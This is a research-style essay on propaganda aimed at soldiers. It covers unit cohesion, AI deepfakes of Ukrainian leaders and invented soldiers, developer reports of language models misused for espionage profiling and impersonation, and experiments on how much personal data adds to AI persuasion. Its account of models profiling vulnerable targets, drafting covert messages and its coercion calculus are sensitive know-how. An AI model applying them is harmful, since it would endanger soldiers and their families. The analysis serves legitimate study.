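The historian Omer Bartov made the most damaging criticism in *Hitler's Army* (1991). He studied German divisions on the Eastern Front, where most of the German army fought, and found that casualties repeatedly destroyed the small groups, sometimes within weeks, but the soldiers kept fighting. He attributed this to Nazi belief, fear of Soviet captivity and savage discipline, under which the army executed thousands of its own men. Shils and Janowitz had relied mostly on prisoners taken in the west, who had less to fear from surrender.

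Discipline deters surrender in Ukraine too. Russians who surrender voluntarily risk prison, and Russian units fired on the three men leaving Kupiansk. A soldier may find a message convincing and still stay for fear that his own side would shoot him. Even a successful surrender may only postpone the danger. ArmyInform reports that at least 237 Russians were killed or went missing after Russia recovered them in prisoner exchanges and sent them back to the front.

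Another objection is that "cohesion" can mean different things. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin argued in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* (2006) that soldiers' shared commitment to a task predicts performance better than how much they like each other. Close friends can also agree to stop fighting. According to Militarnyi, one man in Kupiansk wrote to the chatbot and three surrendered. Nobody has published how they decided, but Shils and Janowitz themselves described German groups that discussed surrendering and then did so together.

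Both objections weaken the idea that close-knit units are immune to propaganda, but neither shows that propaganda works well on them. If Bartov is right, it would if anything be less effective, since leaflets would have to overcome fear and belief as well as friendship.

### Do private messages about family get past the group?

Soldiers can laugh at a leaflet or tear it up together, but a message to a soldier's own phone reaches him alone. If it is about his wife or children, his comrades can't decide for him how to respond. In June 2022, Ukraine reported threats of missile strikes on soldiers' family homes if they stayed in the army, which explicitly set their service against their families' safety.

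Shils and Janowitz observed that a soldier's family competes with his unit for his loyalty. They noted that the German authorities told families not to write to the front about their hardships, because a man worried about home was less firmly attached to his group. Phones make such control nearly impossible. Almost half of the Russian prisoners that Ukraine counted had children, so appeals about family would apply to many soldiers. However, nobody has shown that fathers surrender more readily than other men.

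But phones also help soldiers resist these operations. A German soldier in 1944 who heard that his street had been bombed might wait weeks for a letter from home. A Ukrainian soldier today can often call his mother within a minute, show the threatening message to his sergeant and learn that half the company got one. The message might also make him angrier, or more determined to defend the town where his family lives.

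Ukrainian military intelligence published no count of soldiers who left their posts because of the June 2022 threats, or of soldiers who stayed. It is therefore still unclear whether family messages weaken the protection soldiers get from their group. The most likely victims would be soldiers who have just joined a unit, or who are alone in a position and can't reach home to check.

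## What has generative AI been used for against troops so far?

Propagandists have used generative AI against troops mainly to make public videos in which faked leaders and invented soldiers say the war is lost or their commanders have betrayed them. There is much less evidence that anyone has used AI to help them talk to individual soldiers. The closest known cases are a video call in which a fake version of a former Ukrainian president spoke to foreign volunteers, and a Chinese-aligned attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur units of the Syrian army.

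### Forged leaders

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the full-scale invasion, pro-Russian hackers broke into a Ukrainian media website and posted a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky. The fake Zelensky said he had resigned and fled Kyiv, and told the armed forces to surrender and save their lives. Hackers also put the message in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, and Telegram channels spread the video widely. This account comes from *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine*, a survey by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

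The deepfake of Zelensky was crude, with his head on a pale, motionless body. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) reports that Zelensky quickly dismissed it on Instagram and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed it. The government had already warned soldiers not to believe that he would surrender. That warning may have mattered more than the fake's poor quality, since it would have worked against a good fake too.

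Soldiers were clearly an intended audience, because the fake Zelensky gave them an order. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels soon admitted that the video was fake, but boasted that it had still made some Ukrainian troops surrender. Their boast is weak evidence that any did, since the channels wanted the operation to look successful.

Later forgeries of Ukrainian commanders were subtler. In November 2023 pro-Kremlin sources made three videos in which General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, seemed to accuse Zelensky of killing Zaluzhnyi's aide and to warn that he might soon die himself. Awkward gestures and facial expressions gave the videos away, although DFRLab thought they showed how much deepfakes had improved since the Zelensky video. The fake Zaluzhnyi gave no order. The makers seem to have wanted to turn both the army and the public against the president.

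In late June 2025, Russian Telegram channels circulated a video in which Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, seemed to say that the authorities were leaving dead soldiers unidentified to avoid paying compensation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1133*, the pictures came from genuine footage of 16 May, but the voice did not match the original recording. Hive Moderation, a detection tool, also rated the audio as overwhelmingly AI-generated. The claim would matter most to soldiers and their families, much like the false payment alert that troops in the Donbas received in 2015, but the makers published the video publicly.

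Forgeries can also make people doubt genuine messages. Researchers at University College Cork studied nearly 5,000 tweets from the first seven months of 2022, when a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing peace appeared, according to Lero, an Irish research centre. Gizmodo reported that the researchers found people dismissing real footage as fake. The study did not look at soldiers in particular, but a soldier who reacted this way might ignore a real order or a real offer of safe surrender.

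### Invented soldiers

A leader shown in a deepfake can go on camera to deny it. When the soldier in a video is invented, his supposed unit can sometimes deny it instead. After a TikTok video showed supposed members of the 117th Territorial Defence Brigade asking Zaluzhnyi to oust the government, the brigade said that these people had never served in it. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation suggested that the makers had used deepfake technology. Most invented soldiers since then have given no name or unit, so there is nobody to contradict them.

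AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers giving up their weapons or weeping on their way to the front became common in November 2025, when Russian troops were closing in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine. Dozens of these videos drew millions of views in total, according to AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

Many of the clips came from Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, asked it for videos of 20 false claims, and it produced 16. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found Sora's watermark on clips in a post claiming that thousands of Ukrainians were surrendering in Pokrovsk. The clips also contained obvious mistakes. Some of the men had no faces, one wore his flag patch upside down, and a group of prisoners stood still while armed captors shouted at them to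 move.

The best-known clip shows a tearful conscript on his way to the town of Chasiv Yar who says he is only 23 and doesn't want to die, though Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced his face to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian video streamer, and the clip to a TikTok account that had posted dozens like it. Several used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Putin who lives in New York and said somebody had taken his likeness without his consent. The Kyiv Independent used Hive Moderation to confirm that both the picture and sound came from Sora.

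Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the TikTok account. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025) reports that the Centre for Countering Disinformation attributed the Pokrovsk surrender clips to a coordinated Russian campaign. This source is an entry in an incident database whose summaries are AI-generated. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* reports that NBC News reviewed 21 videos of Ukrainian soldiers and described their makers as unknown. TikTok deleted the accounts that seemed to be responsible. OpenAI said it had investigated but gave no details.

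Most of the evidence suggests that the main audience was the foreign public. DW found the conscript clip in a dozen languages, and *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) found that such videos had spread especially in Germany and Hungary. GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network, judged that the aim was to weaken international support for Ukraine. Soldiers in Pokrovsk could see whether their own units were surrendering, but soldiers elsewhere, recruits and families could not.

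Other clips targeted Ukrainians. *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes two from the spring of 2026 that the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske investigated and attributed to Russia. The table compares them with the 2025 clips and with clips of fake American soldiers from the Iran war, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact investigated in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026).

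| Video | Where it appeared | Views | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript aged "only 23", November 2025 | X account in Hungarian (most-viewed copy) | At least 1.8 million | Foreign public |
| Soldier asks why he fights while "they" build a third house on the French Riviera, 7 May 2026 | Facebook page called "Soldier's Truth" | More than 915,000 | Ukrainians |
| Soldier says Zelensky will not stop the war until "no one is left", 30 April 2026 | TikTok | 425,000 | Ukrainians |
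| Crying or suffering US soldiers, April 2026 | 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube | 29.6 million in total | American public |

Not all videos of fake soldiers come from an enemy. In several of the American ones, a shivering or weeping soldier asks viewers to follow the account. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, said many such accounts have economic motives. They can earn money from views, sell things or lead followers to fraudulent websites. The videos may still hurt military families. Shannon Razsadin, who runs a nonprofit for them, said the clips made them more anxious and led them to question what was real.

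In July 2026, AI-generated videos appeared on social media showing Polish soldiers criticising Ukraine, the European Union and the Polish government. NASK, a Polish state research institute, and Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation linked the videos to Russia, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign*. The entry, another AI-generated summary, says the videos "flooded" social media but gives no view count. Poland was not at war and the messages were political, so the makers were probably using the uniform to win the public's trust.

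### The thousand videos that Sensity found

Sensity, a company that detects deepfakes, has made the most direct claim that such videos target troops. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, April 2026) reported that Sensity had found more than 1,000 similar videos on social media and identified a core set of 60 that AI had manipulated. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* says the same research found more than 1,000 synthetic videos, so it is unclear whether Sensity confirmed the use of AI in all of them or only in the 60.

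Some of the videos are entirely artificial, while others combine real footage with AI-generated faces or voices. New or anonymous accounts usually post them first on TikTok or Telegram. If a video attracts attention, other accounts repost it on Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube, and then pro-Russian military bloggers or news sites pick it up. Francesco Cavalli, Sensity's founder, said there were now thousands of videos for smaller audiences, so "no single clip needs to go viral to be effective". He contrasted this with the old fear of a single fake video of a president.

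Sensity's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* identifies Ukrainian troops, the Ukrainian public and Western opinion as the three targets. Material aimed at troops makes false claims of encirclement and heavy losses, shows officers insulting recruits or admitting to sending "cannon fodder" to the front, and presents surrender as a sensible way out. Ukrainian soldiers received much the same messages by text in 2015. Sensity argues the aim is to wear soldiers down and make them doubt their commanders, not to start a mutiny.

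Sensity may well be right about the videos' aim, but it inferred that aim from their content. It gives no figures for how many soldiers watched them, believed them or fought less well afterwards. The company also sells deepfake detection, so it benefits if customers think the threat is serious. Even if the videos target troops, they are not personalized.

### AI-altered footage of captured villages

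Russian bloggers and units have also used AI to fake victories. In the summer of 2026 they began posting large numbers of videos that appear to show Russian soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian villages that Russia had not captured. The makers take real footage of a village, probably filmed for the purpose, and use AI to add the soldier and the flag. Because the village is real, the fake can pass one of the usual checks on war footage, which is to match the buildings and roads to a map.

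The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, counted at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August. Commercial software rated at least ten of them as altered, with high confidence. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes soldiers of impossible size and a flag that melts into a roof. The software pointed to Sora and Seedance, which is made by the Chinese company ByteDance, as the likely generators. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April, so the makers will have to rely more on other tools.

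ISW concluded that this "appears to be a grassroots effort" by several bloggers and some units, not a centralized or standard military practice. The videos featured at least ten regiments and brigades. Some of these units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met their deadlines. One Russian source claimed that a general dismissed the commanders of a regiment and one of its battalions after the unit published an altered video from the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz.

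But the Russian state also benefits from the videos. An official army channel posted at least two suspected fakes. At least four appeared on 3 and 4 July, around the time Putin claimed his forces had taken the town of Kostyantynivka, a claim he repeated in a call with Donald Trump on 4 July. ISW therefore also calls the footage part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both descriptions can be true if officials exploit fakes they did not order.

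The likely audiences are Russian commanders, the public and the US government. A Ukrainian soldier who saw a video of a Russian flag over a village behind him might fear that he was cut off, but ISW does not report that anyone sent the videos to troops for that purpose.

### A fake president on a video call

The clearest case of a deepfake being used in direct contact with soldiers is a video call to members of Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers. Sometime before late April 2024, hackers used doctored footage of former president Petro Poroshenko to pose as him on Zoom. They got the volunteers to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky, and a recording of the call then leaked. The Kyiv Independent concluded that Russian disinformation actors were responsible.

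The hackers blamed a poor connection for the flaws in the picture. Troops near a front line are used to bad connections, so this excuse would work on many of them. DFRLab called the operation a more targeted use of AI than the public videos, and thought deepfakes were being aimed at narrow groups because the fakes had not yet fooled a broad audience.

However, the hackers did not ask the volunteers to desert or surrender. They seem to have wanted embarrassing statements to publish, which would make the public the final audience. The known details also don't show that AI chose the words, and a person may have done all the talking while appearing as Poroshenko.

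### The attempt to recruit around Uyghur units in Syria

The most detailed evidence of a language model helping someone approach people around an army comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who was interested in ethnic Uyghurs recently recruited into the new Syrian army. The operator offered to pay people with access to the Uyghurs' units, which China calls terrorist, to report on them.

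The operator first used software other than Claude to collect conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned this material into profiles, which noted who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. Claude then scored candidates by how approachable they seemed.

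The operator worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the Syrian dialect, translated the replies and gave advice during conversations that lasted several days. The operator also told it to act as an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for dialect, military terms and psychology. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic banned the accounts and suspected, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

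Claude therefore helped identify people, write messages and sustain contact, which are three of the five steps of an operation through the phone. But the purpose was espionage, and the people approached were not necessarily soldiers, though they may have had access to the Uyghur units. Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted the offer.

### Other reports from AI developers

Anthropic also found Russian spies using Claude against Ukrainian targets, most often government, military and diplomatic staff. The spies built automated systems that registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and detected when recipients fell for them. They also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations, turning off read receipts so that the owners would not notice. Victims of the WhatsApp takeovers included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Although AI helped send hostile messages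 to military staff, the spies were trying to get into accounts and steal data rather than change the recipients' views.

In another case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They used a copy of his account to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that AI was involved. They were not soldiers, but someone could use the same method to imitate a soldier's friend.

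OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar techniques aimed at civilians. Accounts that were probably Chinese used ChatGPT to draft emails offering paid consulting work to American state officials and policy analysts. In one case, the user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and told ChatGPT to tailor the email to that person. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent the emails. They closely resemble the offers from fake headhunters that the US Navy warned its sailors about in 2025.

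The same report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist made first contact, then sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers took over with help from ChatGPT. The scammers' own records suggested they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time. Hamas and Russian agents have used fake romances against soldiers, so this kind of automation would suit them, but the report does not connect the scam to any army.

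OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo described the general pattern in October 2025 as "new tools to do the same old job", according to the American television station WPTV. Later reports largely fit that description. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is about social media posts on data centres and tariffs, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about the promotion of a supposed expert institute.

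The security company The Media Trust claims that AI-enabled phishing targeted 277 US bases and reached 4.3 million attacks in July 2026. The claim appears in *Phishing Campaign Targets 99% of US Military Bases During Heightened US-Iran Tensions* (Olson, 2026), a sponsored article by a member of the firm. Phishing is used to commit fraud and break into systems, so these figures do not show that anyone was trying to change what soldiers believed or did. The rise in attacks during the Iran war also does not show who sent them.

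### How far the evidence goes

Public evidence shows AI-made videos about soldiers, a deepfake used in a call with soldiers, and a language model used to recruit people around military units. It includes no confirmed case of a language model writing personalized messages to enemy soldiers to make them surrender, desert or hesitate.

Such a case could easily go unnoticed. AI developers can see how people use the models they run, but Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live. A state can also run a model on its own computers, where no outside company can monitor it. OpenAI found that Chinese operators were already using local models for covert influence campaigns. Recipients can't confirm that a message was AI-generated either. DFRLab noted in 2024 that publicly available tools cannot reliably detect AI-generated text, especially when it is short.

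## Does AI tailoring make messages more persuasive?

In experiments, giving an AI personal facts about the reader has made its arguments only slightly more persuasive, if at all. In the largest test, the gain was less than half a point on a 100-point scale. AI can change opinions, and in that test it did so better through conversation than through a fixed message, but neither finding shows that knowing who the reader is helps. The experiments tested arguments, mostly on paid civilians, so the results may not apply to a soldier who gets a threat containing his real home address.

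### How the experiments work

In most of these studies, researchers pay volunteers to rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a group. One group might talk to an AI instructed to change their minds, while a control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so the conversation is the likely cause of any later difference. If the people who talked to the persuasive AI end at an average of 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is ten percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

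To measure how much personal facts add to an AI's persuasiveness, researchers need to have two groups talk to the same AI and give it facts about the people in only one group. If they instead compare a personalized AI with a human persuader, or with no persuasion at all, they can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the AI itself.

### Does AI persuade better than people?

The answer has changed as models have improved. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found insufficient evidence that AI and humans differ in persuasiveness overall. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

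*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI against much stronger opponents. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which topics to argue, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results for UK policy questions, measured against a neutral chat.

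| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. To stay covert, an AI posing as a soldier's friend would also have to write at a human length and speed, so it might be no more persuasive than a skilled person, though it could hold many more conversations at once.

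However, shortening messages may not make them much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, researchers told an AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It wrote about half as many words per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. The effect weakened when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

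Evidence doesn't have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and that people were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. It could move average belief substantially in both directions, although later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. A lie sent to soldiers might therefore work until their commanders correct it. But a soldier who reads that his position is surrounded can sometimes check for himself, which is harder with a conspiracy theory.

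The experiments provide less evidence about actions. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for one with a professional canvasser. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the action costs no more than a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated.

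When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would hardly matter to a sender who wants a soldier to surrender tonight, but one trying to wear down a brigade's morale over a winter would probably have to keep sending messages.

### Does a conversation work better than a fixed message?

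*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to compare conversations with an AI to messages written by one. British adults either talked to an AI or read a 200-word message that the same AI had written. The conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with one model and 52 percent more persuasive with another. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to one of the models remained.

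Argyle and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. All four kinds of AI persuasion they tested changed attitudes, but neither interaction nor microtargeting had much more effect than a single generic message. The disagreement may come from how the conversations were designed. An AI that supplies new facts in each turn may persuade people more than one that mainly asks them to reflect on their views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of checkable information an AI supplied strongly predicted how persuasive it was.

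The texts sent to soldiers in the Donbas did not invite a reply, whereas Ukrainian police describe weeks of correspondence over Telegram. If conversation does persuade better, an AI that can reply convincingly is useful to a sender even when it knows nothing about the soldier.

### What personal facts add

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 600 short debates among 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the debates, one side received information on its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

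GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had these facts. Its odds of moving a participant towards greater agreement were then 81 percent higher than those of a human opponent who had none. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 won about 64 percent of the time. Without the facts, its odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

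The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with personal facts to a person without them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers published a correction in September 2026 because they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the facts raised the odds by 49 percent, with a plausible range from a 3 percent reduction to a 128 percent increase. The debates are therefore consistent with either a large benefit from personalization or none.

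Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect much more precisely. They ran three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues, and counted 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes the version later published in *Science* and gives a figure of more than 42,000 participants. The counts probably differ because some people took part more than once.

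The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. In the simplest, the AI saw the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In another, the researchers trained models on earlier conversations and nine more facts about each participant, such as age and party. In the most elaborate, a second model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point in any experiment.

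Other changes mattered much more:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of the same model (GPT-4o) instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
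| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them comes from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Using a better model and telling it to cite evidence would make a sender's messages more persuasive by several times as much as giving it a file on the recipient, at least in political arguments. These tests ended in May 2025, and newer models may use personal facts more skilfully.

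### Why the estimates differ

Early studies disagreed about whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) listed three in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant benefit from giving GPT-4 demographic and political data. Matz and colleagues found a significant benefit from matching messages to psychological profiles, and Simchon and colleagues found a slight one from matching political advertisements to personality.

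Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The debate study had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and personal information, so its estimates could be far off in either direction. The different units also make the results look further apart than they are. An 81 percent rise in the odds looks much larger than 0.43 points, but a simpler analysis of the same debates found a difference of 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 9 percent of the scale's length. That difference is between a personalized AI and a human, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

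The measured effect of tailoring also depends on how persuasive the generic message is. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left it little room for evidence. An AI that can fill nine minutes with relevant facts may already be about as persuasive as it can be, so a few details about the reader add little. An AI can also do some tailoring during a conversation without a file on the person. If someone types that they oppose a housing plan because of the traffic, the AI can respond to that argument.

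Personalization can also make messages less persuasive. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that an AI using personal information did worse in debates than one making plain arguments, but that a version combining personalization with fabricated statistics did better. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people discussed defence spending with chatbots that appealed to particular values. Chatbots that matched a person's values were persuasive, but over half of liberals who talked to the one arguing for higher spending reinforced their original position. If tailoring persuades some readers and repels others, its average effect may be close to zero.

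A database may reveal a soldier's age and home town, but not whether he resents or admires his commander. If the sender guesses wrong, the message might strengthen the soldier's resolve.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most persuasion experiments, the participant has agreed to discuss the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

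Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. These figures are not directly comparable with the shifts on 100-point scales in the other studies. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

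The covert chatbot resembles a false friend who writes to a soldier for weeks and occasionally says the war is pointless. The result suggests that such remarks might achieve little. But the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while a false friend can raise it every evening. The participants also weren't writing to somebody they thought loved them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers too, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

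*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent studies in which researchers varied chatbots' emotional language and personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

### From paid volunteers to soldiers

Hackenburg, Salvi and their colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour and discussed policy online, in no danger. NATO's researchers tested messages on soldiers during the 2018 exercise, but they did not use today's language models or measure how much personal facts added to a message's persuasiveness. Applying the civilian results to troops therefore involves several guesses.

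Personal facts could help much more than the experiments suggest, because they could get a soldier to read the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. According to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure", so it doesn't test whether people would read the message. A soldier can delete a text from an unknown number after three words. A text that opens with the soldier's name and battalion is harder to ignore, but an experiment that pays everyone to read the message can't detect that benefit.

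Another difference is that a soldier has far more reason to distrust an enemy army than a voter has to distrust a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling them that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive. A short warning can also help people resist AI political persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

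A sender can avoid this distrust by pretending to be a comrade or a girlfriend, but then has to hide the AI as well, which may make the messages less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the effect might vanish when the AI belongs to an enemy.

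The largest gap is in what the person stands to lose. Someone who changes a rating from 40 to 50 loses nothing, but a Russian soldier who surrenders voluntarily risks prison or being shot by his own side. Firmly held views also seem harder to change. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot shifted Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, well below the shifts on many policy questions. A soldier who comes to agree that his war is pointless may still stay with his unit for the reasons Shils and Janowitz described.

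Some of these differences may make AI more effective against soldiers. A message that shifts average opinion by one point might be enough to persuade a hungry soldier who has been thinking about surrender for a month. Exhaustion and isolation may also make soldiers easier to persuade than rested study volunteers who can check claims online. The civilian results therefore don't set an upper limit on a message's effect at the front.

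Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to such a powerful tool, its effects should be visible. This is a fair challenge to forecasts of mass persuasion, but it is weaker for private messages to soldiers because outsiders rarely see them.

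### Why a threat with a true address is different

Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. A threat need not involve persuasion or manipulation. The Russian messages that Ukraine reported in June 2022 only had to make a soldier believe that staying in the army would lead to a missile strike on his family, not that the invasion was just.

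A simple calculation shows what the sender needs. Suppose the soldier thinks there is a probability *p* of an attack on his home if he stays, and a probability *q* if he leaves. Let *L* be the harm an attack would do and *C* the cost of leaving, including prison and disgrace. The threat gives him a reason to leave if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

The soldier's opinion of the war doesn't appear in this formula, except perhaps as part of *C*. The gap between *p* and *q* matters instead. If missiles are already falling on his town at random, his family is in danger whether he stays or goes, so a general threat gives him no reason to desert. A message with his name and street suggests that somebody has singled out his house and will spare it if he obeys. The address can therefore have a large effect even if it adds nothing to the argument, and no experiment that measures agreement with policy statements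 would detect that effect.

However, including a soldier's home address in a threat is weak evidence of real danger. Duke University researchers bought the home addresses of American military personnel for cents each, and a sender with such a list may have no missile available or no intention of striking a particular soldier's home. A wrong address may even reassure the recipient by showing that the sender is bluffing.

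Frightened people don't necessarily do this calculation. At least one American military wife fled her home after the "CyberCaliphate" threats of 2015, although the senders seem to have used few personal facts. Fear may also have effects the sender never asked for, such as a sleepless night or a distracted hour on guard.

In other operations, too, personal facts often help the sender deceive a soldier about who is writing. The name of his commander makes a forged order look real, and details from his unit's group chat help an impostor pass for a friend. Using facts this way is different from tailoring an argument to the soldier's age or politics.

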